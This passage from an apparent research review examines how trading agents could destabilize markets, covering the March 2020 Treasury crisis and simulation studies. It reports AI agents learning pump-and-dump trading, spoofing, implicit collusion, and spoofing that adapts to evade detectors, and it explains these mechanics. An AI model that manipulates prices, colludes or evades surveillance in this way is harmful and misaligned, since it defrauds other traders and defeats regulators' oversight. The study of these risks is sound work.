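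According to Tooze (2020), Vissing-Jorgensen's early work suggested that hedge funds had sold less than either foreign holders or mutual funds. Mutual funds had to pay investors who were withdrawing their money. ICI, the funds' trade association, disputes that bond funds added much to the distress. It points out that they sold $9.6 billion on 13 March, three times as much as on 6 March, yet the gap between buying and selling prices for the 10-year bond widened by the same amount on both days. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a market that can absorb a sale one day may be unable to absorb it a week later.

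More detailed evidence comes from *Market Liquidity in Treasury Futures Market During March 2020* (Gousgounis, Mixon and colleagues, 2025), which used confidential records that identify the traders in 10-year Treasury futures. It found that asset managers' orders raised trading costs the most, while basis traders' orders had no measurable effect. But a fund that closes a basis trade buys futures and sells bonds, so any harm would appear mainly in the bond market, which these records do not cover.

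Whatever the exact shares, few of these sellers gained from the crisis. Schrimpf and colleagues describe many of the leveraged investors as having "negative convexity", meaning they lose money when volatility rises and have to sell as prices fall. Some rule-based funds also fit this description because they cut their holdings whenever volatility passes a limit. Such investors amplify a shock but lose from it, so they don't meet the first of the five conditions.

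### Capacity and willingness

Bond dealers normally buy from clients and hold the bonds until they find another buyer, but regulators and their own managers limit how many they can hold. Dealers' stocks of Treasuries had been growing since 2018 as the government borrowed more, so dealers had little room left when the heavy selling came in March 2020. Duffie's main explanation for the instability is that investors wanted to sell more than dealers could take on.

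Principal trading firms, which use fast automated systems to trade with their own money, also supply liquidity. They rarely hold bonds for long, so they cannot absorb days of one-way selling. In earlier volatile periods, they had offered to trade smaller amounts but replaced their offers faster. In March 2020, large trades repeatedly used up the best offers before anyone replaced them. Dobrev and Meldrum infer from this that dealers and principal trading firms together had cut back on supplying liquidity. They suggest several defensive reasons, including extreme volatility and worries that trading partners might not pay.

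In November 2021, staff of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the market regulators published a joint report on this and other disruptions. Financial Advisor's *U.S. Regulators Inch Closer to Treasuries Market Reforms* says the report described intermediaries' limited capacity and willingness to provide liquidity under stress as a "recurring theme". A dealer lacks capacity when it has no room for more bonds, and lacks willingness when it could trade but chooses not to. An unwilling firm might be protecting itself, as many firms were in the flash crash, or it might be holding back because it profits when liquidity is scarce.

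Suppose a firm handles 200 of every 1,000 trades and earns one tick on each. If it halves its offers in a calm market, rivals take the other 100 trades and its income falls from 200 ticks to 100. Now suppose its rivals are at their limits and can't take those trades, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens to three ticks. The firm then earns 300 ticks on its remaining 100 trades. The gain comes only from the wider gap, so the firm has an incentive to destabilize the market.

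This may be the easiest strategy so far for an agent to learn. It requires no short position and no money spent on pushing prices. The agent only loses some trades, and the reward arrives within seconds, so a horizon of a few trades would be long enough. The firm does need a large share of the business, but that is plausible. Gousgounis and colleagues measured the concentration of liquidity supply in 10-year futures with an index that regulators apply to mergers. Just before the crisis, the index was close to 2,000, the value that five firms of equal size would produce.

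The results give little sign that automated firms behaved this way in March 2020. The firms' share of the liquidity supplied fell, but they still provided more than anyone else. They offered more liquidity when the gap widened, which narrowed it slightly, but less when volatility rose. This pattern fits firms that wanted to earn wide margins but feared sudden losses.

The test is weak, though. The gap was at its minimum of one tick in 94% of the observations, so there was little variation to explain. The estimates are also averages for the whole group, which could hide one firm that held back. And they depend on the assumption that firms see the gap before deciding how much to offer. If the order is reversed, the firms' offers appear to widen the gap at first. Gousgounis and colleagues reject that result because it contradicts economic theory, but a firm that withheld liquidity strategically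 would contradict that theory too.

### Who gained, and how anyone could tell

Investors with cash could buy Treasuries cheaply just before the Federal Reserve pushed prices up. Intermediaries that still had room on their balance sheets could charge much more for each trade. Some investors had programs that waited to trade until the gap between buying and selling prices was narrow, which saved them money without harming anyone.

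These gains do not show that anyone deepened the fall in order to profit. The studies above examined who sold and why liquidity disappeared. They report no cases of predatory trading, but they were not designed to find any.

A predator would have sold bonds and bought futures alongside the distressed funds, then reversed both trades. At first, its orders would have looked like those of a firm protecting itself, as in the LTCM case. A dealer that lent to the funds could also have preyed on them by raising their borrowing costs, but a dealer worried about being repaid would have raised them too.

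To tell constraints from profit seeking, an investigator would need each firm's linked trades in bonds, futures and repo, along with its cash and risk limits. A predator would have had money to spare when it sold, and by late March would have returned close to its original position with a profit. The investigator could also check whether dealers with weak clients sold more of the bonds those clients held than other dealers did. Barbon and colleagues made a similar comparison for brokers in the stock market.

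To investigate suspected withholding, it helps to have records of the offers that firms made and cancelled, not just of completed trades. If a firm repeatedly cut its offers despite having ample room to trade, then restored them once the price gap had widened, its behavior would be hard to explain by fear alone.

Much of this information was missing in 2020. Barth and Kahn had no precise or frequent data on hedge funds' balance sheets, and their data did not cover the part of the repo market where the funds probably did most of their borrowing. Congressional Research Service (2022) noted that parts of the Treasury market were still outside the reporting rules in January 2022.

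### Learning to count on a rescue

The Federal Reserve's purchases protected the financial system, but they also limited the losses of those who had taken the risk. Barth and Kahn knew of no hedge fund that had defaulted on a basis trade, and they believe the spiral could have become far worse without the purchases. Schrimpf and colleagues add that generous central-bank funding may help make such cheap borrowing possible.

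An agent could learn to rely on central bank rescues without knowing what a central bank is. Suppose a position earns 2 in a calm quarter and loses 60 in a crisis, and one quarter in twenty is a crisis. The position loses 1.1 a quarter on average, so training would discourage it. If a rescue limits the crisis loss to 20, the position gains 0.9 a quarter on average, and training would encourage it.

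This would make the market more fragile, because more traders would be borrowing up to their limits. It would not give the agent an incentive to cause a crisis, since the agent would still lose 20 in one. The agent would have that incentive only if the rescue left it better off than it would have been without a crisis.

That could happen once a slump has begun. Suppose bonds normally worth 100 have fallen to 96 and look likely to stay there, and the central bank will buy enough to restore the price if it falls to 94. An agent that bought at 96 would then gain 4 on each bond it still held after the rescue. It could profit by selling some of its bonds to push the price down to 94, provided that it lost less on those sales than it gained on the bonds it kept. Like the trader in the predatory trading model who pushes a rival into default, the agent profits only if the price reaches a threshold.

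This is unlikely in the Treasury market. No agent is likely to move the whole market that far alone, and the Federal Reserve does not publish a price at which it will step in. Past data also contains very few rescues for an agent to learn from. In 2020, yields were still high three days after the announcement, so a heavily indebted trader might have run out of cash before help arrived.

A more predictable rescue would be easier to exploit. A Brookings Institution paper has proposed a central-bank backstop for hedge funds in the basis trade, according to The DESK's *Central Banks should backstop hedge funds arbitraging the basis trade*. If the backstop's terms were public, designers could build them into an agent's training simulator.

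### April 2025 and the reforms

Hedge funds returned to the basis trade. Brattle's *Observations on the Treasury Cash-Futures Basis Trade* describes a study of a group of likely basis traders, whose net holdings of Treasuries fell sharply through 2021 and then grew by $700 billion in two years, to $800 billion at the end of 2023. That growth is consistent with the funds counting on another rescue, but also with the trade having become profitable again. McKenna (2025) put the basis trade at $800 billion in April 2025, well above its estimated peak before the pandemic.

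That month, new US tariffs unsettled markets, and shares and Treasuries again fell together. The 30-year yield rose by 0.46 percentage points in the week to 11 April, the largest weekly rise in nearly four decades, according to State Street Global Advisors' *Making sense of the current US Treasury market*. Lenders asked hedge funds for more collateral, and some funds had to sell.

This time most of the pressure seems to have come from a different trade. Funds had bought Treasuries and bet against interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, hoping that the gap between the two rates would move in their favor. As yields jumped, many had to close these positions. Cyprus Mail's *Tariff fears trigger hedge fund unwind and yield spike* (2025) reported that one trading desk saw the selling mainly in this trade. The mechanism was much the same as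 in 2020, when funds had borrowed to trade on a small price gap and their lenders wanted cash. The selling was again forced, and these reports do not suggest that anyone set out to cause it.

Regulators have tried to make such selling easier to absorb. In July 2021 the Federal Reserve set up two permanent facilities that lend cash against Treasuries, one for domestic institutions and one for foreign authorities, according to the US Treasury's *IAWG Progress Fact Sheet*. A foreign central bank that needs dollars can now borrow them instead of selling its Treasuries. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring principal trading firms to register as dealers. It adopted the rule in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down later that year.

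The largest change is central clearing, in which a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If a dealer buys $100 million of a bond from one client and sells the same amount to another, the two obligations cancel out at the clearing house and take up less of the dealer's limited balance sheet. In *Still the World's Safe Haven?*, Duffie called for a study of whether to make clearing compulsory, warning that the market would otherwise outgrow the dealers' capacity to handle trades. The market is now worth nearly $30 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury Market Disruptions and Policy Options* (2025). The SEC adopted a clearing requirement in December 2023. In February 2025 it postponed the deadlines by a year, to the end of 2026 for many purchases and sales and to mid-2027 for repo.

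Clearing should make it harder for an agent to profit by withholding liquidity, because rivals with more room to trade can replace the offers it withdraws. But a clearing house also requires deposits and may raise them when prices become volatile, as the futures exchange did in March 2020, so clearing could cause some of the forced sales it is meant to help the market absorb. Clearing also does not oblige any firm to keep making offers in a crisis.

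## Can one agent learn to manipulate a price?

Researchers cannot tell from the 2010 and 2020 trading records whether a program would learn to manipulate a market by itself, so they have turned to simulations. In the simplest ones, a single agent learns while all the other traders follow fixed rules, so if the agent ends up manipulating the price, its own training must be the cause.

### When a round trip makes money

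A trade can move the price in two ways. Its permanent impact changes the price for later traders, while its temporary impact affects only the trader's own price, such as the extra she pays to buy quickly. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, defined price manipulation as a round trip that makes a profit on average. They proved that if impact stays the same over time, permanent impact must be linear to rule out manipulation by a trader who knows nothing special about the asset. A trade of four shares must then permanently move the price four times as far as a trade of one, and a sale must push it down as far as an equal purchase pushes it up.

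Suppose a share costs £100 and buying one raises the price by £1. A trader buys four shares one at a time, then sells all four together. Each trade takes place at the midpoint of the prices before and after it. The table compares linear impact with a curved version, in which the price moves with the square root of the trade's size.

| | Linear impact | Square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the four purchases | £104 | £104 |
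| Total paid | £408 | £408 |
| Fall when she sells four shares | £4 | £2 |
| Average price she receives | £102 | £103 |
| Total received | £408 | £412 |
| Profit | £0 | £4 |
| Final price | £100 | £102 |

With square-root impact, her small purchases push the price up, and her one large sale brings it only halfway back. Her £4 comes from the traders on the other side, who sold to her at an average of £102 and bought back at £103. She also makes £4 if she sells four shares short one at a time and buys them back together, which leaves the price at £98.

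Trading costs reduce the profit but may not remove it. If each share costs £1.50 to trade, the plan in the table loses £8. But if she buys 16 shares one at a time and sells them in four blocks of four, she makes £64 before costs and pays £48 in costs. The gain grows with the square of the number of trades, while the costs grow only in proportion to it. Huberman and Stanzl used this fact in their proof. A trader who could keep increasing the number of trades would make unlimited profits, so they treat linear permanent impact as a requirement for a functioning market.

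*Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) reports that empirical studies usually find curved impact for large orders, often close to a square root. Such a curve is a reason to look for profitable manipulation, but it doesn't prove that the opportunity exists. Manipulation would be easy if the curve described permanent impact, but Huberman and Stanzl allow temporary impact to be curved, and a study that mixes the two could mistake one for the other. A market can also produce a curve without offering profitable round trips. In *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), the price responds linearly to net buying, and the curve comes from other traders' opposing orders. Every round trip in that model loses money or breaks even.

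### An agent with 500 practice runs

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a market where the opportunity certainly exists and trained an agent in it. Each episode has 21 steps. At step t the agent trades v units, with v positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, up to 15 units either way. The price then follows

S_t = S_{t−1} + f(v_t) + σξ_t, where f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

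Here σ is the volatility and ξ_t is a random draw from a normal distribution. The agent trades at S_{t−1} + κv_t, so κ sets the temporary impact. The researchers chose θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1. The impact would be linear at δ = 1 and would follow the square root at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.1, a trade six times as large moves the price only 20% further.

The agent must start and finish with no holding. Its expected profit is

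E[X] = −Σ f(v_t)(v_{t+1} + … + v_T) − κ Σ v_t²

The first sum is what the agent gains or loses because each trade changes the price of later ones, and the second is the temporary cost. Suppose the agent buys 0.2 units in each of the first 18 steps and sells 1.2 in each of the last three. By this formula, it gains about 0.0025 from its effect on the price and pays about 0.0015 in temporary costs, for a profit of 0.0010. That is close to the most it can earn by buying at one constant speed and selling at another. If impact were linear with the same coefficients, the same trades would lose 0.0013.

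The agent used deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method for actions that can take any size. One neural network, the critic, estimates a trade's future reward, and another, the actor, chooses trades with high estimates. The agent observed its holding, the step number and the price, but had no equations for price impact. Early in training it mixed purchases and sales, but by the end of 500 episodes it bought for 20 steps and sold everything on the last one.

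Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a model-based trader that knew the form of the equations but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from simulated purchases. This trader then calculated the best round trip for its estimates. They also compared it with two plans that used the true values. One had a single buying speed and a single selling speed, and the other came from a numerical optimizer that could vary every trade. The table gives the average profit, in ten-thousandths, over 1,000 new episodes, or over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure for the model-based trader. An asterisk marks a profit that differs from zero at the 5% significance level.

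| Trader | Information | High volatility (0.0168) | Medium (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed plan | True values | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Optimized plan | True values | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| Learning agent | 500 episodes | 11 | 5* | 5* |
| Model-based trader | 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Model-based trader | 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |

With equal numbers of samples, the agent beat the model-based trader at every volatility. At medium volatility, it did better even when the model-based trader had ten times as many samples. At low volatility, the larger sample gave accurate estimates, and the model-based trader earned more than twice as much as the agent. The model-based trader's figure of 1 at medium volatility means little, since only 5% of the repetitions produced a result distinguishable from zero, about as many as would be expected by chance.

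The high volatility is the realistic level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The other two levels are about a sixth and an eighth as high. At the realistic level, even the plans that used the true values made no profit that the tests could distinguish from luck. The agent's behaviour seems to have changed little between levels, because the standard deviation of its results is about 2.6 times the volatility at all three. If its true average profit is 5 ten-thousandths, it would take about 59,000 round trips at realistic volatility to distinguish that from zero by the standard of evidence used in earlier sections.

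The profit also depends on an extreme curve. If δ is 0.5 and the other coefficients stay the same, the best two-speed plan earns about 95% less.

Although the agent and the model-based trader had equal sample sizes, the agent had an advantage because its reward formula contained the true value of κ. The model-based trader had to estimate κ from price changes and average prices over whole orders. In this market the price paid differs from the previous price by exactly κ times the trade, so a trader who compared the two could have calculated κ from a single purchase. Bad estimates were common at high volatility and led to large losses. The model-based trader made a statistically significant loss in 46% of the repetitions with 500 orders and 33% of those with 5,000. Trading the maximum at every step costs about 1.4, nearly 3,000 times the agent's average profit. Losses close to that size in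 those repetitions would be enough to produce the averages in the table.

### What the reward formula supplied

The agent's reward at each step was

r_t = S_t v_t − κv_t²

As written, the formula adds the value of whatever the agent buys to its reward. A cash-flow reward would begin with −S_t v_t, because a purchase takes money out of the trader's account. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that the reward for a single step is highest at v = S_t/(2κ), which is always a purchase when the price is positive. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first instead.

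In this market, buying first and selling first are equally profitable, and the sign of the formula broke the tie in favor of buying first. Discounting also favors buying first. The agent's discount factor was 0.99, so a reward on the last step counts for 82% of one on the first. An agent that receives credit for buying now and a debit for selling later therefore comes out ahead even if its trades never move the price.

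The experiment's rules made the agent close its position on the final step, so the sale at the end was not its choice either. Together with a reward for buying, that rule would tend to produce 20 purchases and one large sale even in a market that no one could manipulate.

The size of the purchases is harder to attribute to the formula. At a price of 1, S_t/(2κ) is 1,667 units, far above the limit of 15, yet the agent's trades shrank during training. The spread of its results suggests that it bought about 0.05 units a step. With equal purchases and one final sale, the plan is profitable only below about 0.14 units a step, and the agent settled in the bottom 1% of the range open to it. The agent did learn, but it may have learned only that trades are expensive. The temporary cost of the final sale grows with the square of the holding, which is a reason to keep the holding small in any market.

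An agent that had learned to exploit the curve would also have started selling earlier. The agent earned about 0.0005 on average, which by the paper's formula is the most that equal purchases followed by a single sale can earn. Spreading the sale over the last three or four steps would have doubled that. Training the same agent in a market with linear impact would help to tell the explanations apart. If it still bought for 20 steps and then sold, the curve had little influence on its choice.

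So the experiment is weak evidence for the fourth condition, that training can lead an agent to discover the strategy. It is better evidence of a different danger, that a mistake in a reward formula could cause a real trading program to make money by pushing the price, as this agent did on average, even if nobody had looked for a manipulative strategy.

### Buying first, then selling to trend followers

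An agent can also profit from how other traders respond to it. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, simulated a market with 900 traders who placed orders in turn. Each trader weighed how far the price was from a fixed fair value of 10,000, whether the price had recently risen or fallen, and a random element. The maximum weight on the recent trend was 100 times the maximum for either of the others. Many were therefore positive-feedback traders, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls.

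Mizuta added one more trader, which could buy a share, sell a share or do nothing after every ten orders. Its plan was a list of 800 of these actions. A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, started with 10,000 random lists and ran each one through the simulated market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists, replaced many of the others with mixtures of two good ones, and changed some actions at random. After 1,500 rounds it had run 15 million simulations.

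In the winning list, the trader bought heavily at the start. The price rose, the trend followers bought in response, and the price kept rising after the trader had almost stopped buying. The trader then sold at the higher prices. This is the pattern of a pump-and-dump scheme, though the trader spread no false rumours and influenced the others only through its purchases. The price also swung more widely than it did without the trader.

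Mizuta then repeated the search on a fixed record of prices that the trader could not affect, as firms do when they test a strategy on past data. This time the trader mostly bought shares while they were below fair value. A program that trains only on historical prices cannot learn this kind of manipulation, because the data don't show how its own orders would have changed those prices.

This is cleaner evidence of discovery than the experiment with curved impact. The score was trading profit, with any shares left at the end counted at fair value, and none of the three actions is manipulative by itself. But the search ran only once, and every simulation used the same random numbers. It produced a fixed sequence of actions that could not adapt to different market conditions, and Mizuta acknowledges that nobody could test it on new data. The trend followers also never learned from their losses,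 however often the search exploited them.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

Spoofing, the offence to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty, requires other traders to respond to orders that the spoofer means to cancel. Early research included this tactic among the agent's choices. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represented a trader's progress towards a target portfolio as moves on a small grid, with an illiquid market as an obstacle. The trader could make honest trades or "manipulative" ones that shifted the obstacle. When both cost the same, manipulation was among the best actions in most positions, and from one position it cut the number of moves needed to reach the target from four to two.

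Raising the cost of a manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, removed it from the best plan, but making the move less reliable did not. Even when manipulation worked only 10% of the time, it was still among the best actions in some positions. The researchers calculated these plans from the full rules of the grid, without trial and error, so the results show when spoofing would be profitable but not whether an agent would discover it.

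*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) addresses that question more directly. Its market maker can place a small or a large order to buy or sell at the best price, trade immediately, or do nothing. Any unfilled order disappears before the next step. The market maker can spoof only through a sequence of actions, in which it places a large order on one side and then an order on the other.

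Suppose the market maker wants to sell shares it holds. It first places a large order to buy, which makes demand look strong. Other traders expect the price to rise and hurry to buy, so the market maker's genuine offer to sell, which it places next, is more likely to find a buyer. The researchers measured this effect in Nasdaq data from April 2023. When Cisco's order book was "sell-heavy", meaning that more than twice as many shares were on offer at the best price as buyers wanted, an offer to sell had a 7% chance of being taken within five seconds. When the imbalance ran the other way, the chance was 18%.

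The reward in this model is the change in the market maker's wealth minus a penalty for holding a large position. Cartea and colleagues derived conditions under which the best strategy includes spoofing for some sizes of that penalty. All six stocks they examined met these conditions, whether the market maker acted every half second, every second or every five seconds. The smaller the penalty, the more often spoofing was optimal, because the market maker lost less reward if someone accepted its large order. Sometimes it even gained from such a trade, since it could quickly resell the shares to the buyers its order had attracted.

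The result applies to any learning method that finds the best strategy, but it doesn't show how long that would take or whether a particular agent would find it. The designers also gave the agent an action whose only advantage is that it can mislead others. A large order in the model trades at most one unit, just as a small one does, and earns the same immediate reward. It differs only in how it shifts the balance of the order book. The agent still has to learn when misleading others is profitable.

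The model also assumes at first that a large order always tilts the book. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, the conditions still held for most stocks if the order failed 20% to 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, the conditions held only if it failed no more than about 4% to 20% of the time.

Spoofing yields its gain on the next step, so even an agent with a short horizon could learn it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reports that an agent Byrd trained on profit alone began spoofing once it could place and cancel orders.

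*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes two related experiments. Shearer and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that people use to judge the market. Wang and Wellman (2020) tested spoofing against detectors that improved in response. The spoofing adapted enough to evade the detectors but became less effective, so a detector can be useful even when it fails to catch spoofing.

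There is little evidence on whether agents built on language models use such schemes. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), two language models with ordinary trading tasks set off alerts only by trading with themselves, though their instructions did not tell them to maximize profit. Such agents could also manipulate prices with words. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) gives a reinforcement-learning trader a language model that writes social media posts, so that it can try to raise a price through posts as well as trades.

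### Moving a price and causing a crisis

The price movements in these experiments are mostly small. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent, buying about 0.05 units a step, would raise the price by roughly 0.0015 before it sold. Random movements over the same 21 steps have a standard deviation of 0.077 at realistic volatility, about 50 times as much. The agent in the spoofing model changes how quickly its orders are filled, but the researchers did not model any effect on the price.

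Mizuta's market comes closest to destabilization, because the trader's purchases set off a larger price movement than they would have caused alone. But nobody in that market has borrowed money, so a fall in price never forces anyone to sell. In the curved-impact market, volatility is constant whatever the agent does. A crisis cannot occur in either market, so neither agent could have learned that one is profitable.

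A manipulator might also avoid a crisis because she still has to close her position. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, the price starts at 10 and each share bought raises it by 1. A trader buys one share at 11 and another at 12. The market then becomes so liquid that her sales don't move the price, and she sells both at 12 for a profit of 1. If liquidity falls instead, she can lose money. Suppose she sells two shares short at 10 without moving the price, and the market then becomes less liquid. She has to buy them back at 11 and 12, and loses 3.

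Liquidity usually dries up in a crisis, as it did in the Treasury market in March 2020. This hurts a trader whose profit depends on closing a position at low cost. The predatory trader in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model avoids this problem because another trader is forced to sell at any price, which supplies the shares the predator needs to buy back. An agent could learn this strategy in simulation only if the simulated market included traders whom a falling price can force to sell.

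## Many agents: coordinated bubbles and unplanned herding

The agents in the previous section each manipulated prices on their own, but a real market could contain many learning agents, and they could destabilize it in two ways. A few large traders might learn to push a price away from its fair value and share the profit. Or many small traders might all sell in response to the same price fall, which would deepen the fall even though every one of them would lose money.

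### Driving a price up together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarizes research by Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on agents that profit together. Their market has a few large speculators with information about an asset's value, positive-feedback traders like the trend followers in Mizuta's market, and arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against mispricing. Reinforcement-learning programs play the speculators.

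They compared two kinds of program. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, remarks published by the European Central Bank, calls the basic kind "reactive" because it only adjusts to the results of past actions. The other kind uses a planning module to help it anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The difference is like that between a chess player who has learned which positions tend to turn out well and one who works through the next few moves.

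Only the planning speculators learned to create bubbles. When good news raised the asset's value, they bought more than the news justified, and the positive-feedback traders followed. The speculators then sold, and the price fell back to the asset's true value. The same strategy works in reverse. The speculators sell until the price is too low, then buy back from traders who sold in response.

In this example, two speculators profit at the expense of positive-feedback traders. Suppose a share is worth £100, and every million shares of net buying raises its price by £1. The speculators buy two million shares each, at an average of £102, and the price reaches £104. Positive-feedback traders respond by buying 1.5 million shares for each £1 of the rise, or six million in all. The speculators sell their four million shares into this demand. The price still rises to £106, and they receive £105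 on average, for a joint profit of £12 million. When the positive-feedback traders eventually sell, the price falls back to £100 and they lose £12 million.

The speculators have an incentive to destabilize the price, because buying a fairly priced share earns them money only if their buying moves the price. A speculator acting alone would make £3 million, half of what each makes when both take part.

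The strategy depends on how strongly other traders follow the price. If they bought only 250,000 shares for each £1 the price rose, the speculators would make 50 pence a share, and trading costs could easily exceed that. In the simulations, too, the planning speculators settled on destabilizing strategies when feedback trading was strong.

Dou identifies two obstacles to this kind of coordination. The first is that each speculator has an incentive to break the plan once a large bubble has formed. Suppose the price has reached £110, nobody else is buying, and the two speculators still hold two million shares each. If they sell together, each receives an average of £108 a share. If one sells first, it receives £109 a share and the other receives £107. The gain from selling first grows with the size of their holdings.

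The other obstacle is that punishment is weak when no large bubble appears. If a speculator fails to join at the start, the price hardly moves, and its partners have little profit to withhold from it. Dou reports that the programs, without communicating, overcame both obstacles with "compounded price-trigger rules". These rules build on a simpler strategy from the researchers' earlier work on collusion.

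### Price triggers and cartels

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators who trade on private information. Each wants to buy when the asset is underpriced, but every purchase raises the price for all of them, so they would earn more if they all bought less.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives exact benchmarks for a similar market with two informed traders. Suppose both know that a share is worth £1 more than its price, and each 1,000 shares of net orders raises the price by 47 pence. The table uses the paper's competitive and cartel benchmarks, and its last row follows from the same price rule.

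| | Shares ordered | Price rise | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 707 each | 67p | £236 each |
| Both hold back | 530 each | 50p | £265 each |
| One cheats | 795 and 530 | 62.5p | £298 and £199 |

A trader that cheats on the cartel gains £33 once. If the other trader responds by competing, the cheater then earns £29 less per round than under the cartel, so two such rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Traders can make this threat without any agreement by using a price-trigger strategy, in which each trader holds back while the price stays within a certain range and trades aggressively for a time if the price leaves it.

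But other people's random orders also move the price. In this example they typically move it about 47 pence in either direction, which easily hides the 12.5 pence that cheating adds. Price triggers therefore need a market with little random trading. Goldstein reports that the learning programs used them at low levels of random trading and failed to collude at intermediate levels.

At high levels of noise, the programs again earned more than competitive profits, this time because they tended to give up on aggressive orders after one happened to lose money, not because of any threat. Those orders would still have made money on average. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity", and an observer who sees only the profits cannot tell it from a cartel.

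Tran and Yu devised a test of whether agents react to a rival's cheating. They copied a running market, including all the random events to come, and made one agent cheat for a single round in the copy. Any difference in its rival's behavior between the copy and the original must then be due to the cheating. In their trading market, Q-learning agents moved 86% of the way from the competitive level of trading to the cartel level, but they did not react when a rival cheated, and cheating would have been profitable. In a market with much less noise, they did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This is one replication with its own settings, but it weakens the evidence that price triggers hold such cartels together.

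The researchers also tested language models. The models that weren't told to punish never did, and they earned no more than competitive profits. Some small models trained with reinforcement learning earned cartel-like profits by accident. One learned to make its order size equal to the asset value given in its instructions. In a market with twice as much random trading, two copies of this model earned 15% more than competing traders would, although each would have traded the same way alone.

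Another experiment is relevant to the fourth condition, discovery through training. In a game where two firms set prices, Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it unless the model deterred the rival with a costly price war. A price war would have been profitable overall, but the model never learned to start one, because it tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to being undercut. It did learn to start them when the researchers forced price wars into some of its training.

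A coordinated bubble should be even harder to find by chance, since several agents have to try the right trades in the right order at the same time. That may be why only the planning programs found it. But the models that Tran and Yu trained had at most four billion parameters, and a far more capable model might think of the strategy without having to find it by chance. In their pricing game, GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cut without being told to punish it, though it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

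### Following the trend, and riding it

Language models could also act as the positive-feedback traders. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put language-model agents in a simulated auction market and found that they formed expectations by extrapolating from recent prices. A group of speculators could sell to agents like these.

Small differences between agents can determine whether a bubble forms. *Machine Spirits* (2026) compared the same model, Qwen3-14B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The agents produced a speculative bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 runs without it.

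Other agents may profit from trend followers without coordinating with anyone. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, models a crypto exchange where a herd buys after each price rise and sells after each fall. A "rider" copies the herd for one period and then closes its position. Its own effect on the price cancels out over the round trip, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, and its expected profit is

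λhq − κ

Here λh is how far the herd moves the price each period, q is the chance that the price keeps moving in the same direction, and κ is the fee for a round trip. If the herd moves the price by 1% and ordinary news typically moves it by the same amount, q is about 84%. With a fee of 0.3%, a trader who follows the herd makes about 0.54% each time. A trader who bets against the herd loses money, so seeking profit doesn't lead anyone to calm this market.

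Each rider makes the trend a little more persistent, which raises the others' profit. If riders together trade half as much as the herd, q rises to 86%. At a fee of 0.85%, nobody would ride alone, but everyone would if enough others did. Aldridge shows that learning agents in this position tend to end up either all riding or all staying out, depending on where they start.

A small rider has no incentive to destabilize the market, because it would make the same profit if its own trades had no effect on the price. Riders as a group do gain from the instability they add, though only slightly in this example. A single firm that controlled most of the riding would take that gain into account.

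### Crashes at the owners' expense

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined agents that destabilize a market and lose money by doing so. They gave three language models descriptions of a market and asked each for a single order on a holding of 300 shares. The models differed when there was no news and only the price had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its holding was already losing money. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its holding was at a 3% loss.

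The researchers then built a simulated market for a share worth $100, with hundreds of simple agents that bought and sold as often as one of the models had. Each agent managed 300 shares for one investor and made a decision every four minutes. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

In one experiment, an outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. At that rate, the price should fall about $2.50 before the value traders' buying matches the selling. In another experiment, a seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which was meant to produce a fall like the one in the 2010 flash crash. The table gives the average deepest fall with no agents and with 400 agents of each kind.

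| Agents in the market | 120,000-share sale | 220,000-share sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 17.3% |

With 300 DeepSeek agents, the smaller sale led to a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs. These agents held 90,000 shares between them, fewer than the market had absorbed without difficulty. But each sold its whole holding in one order, all within a few minutes of one another and on top of the original sale.

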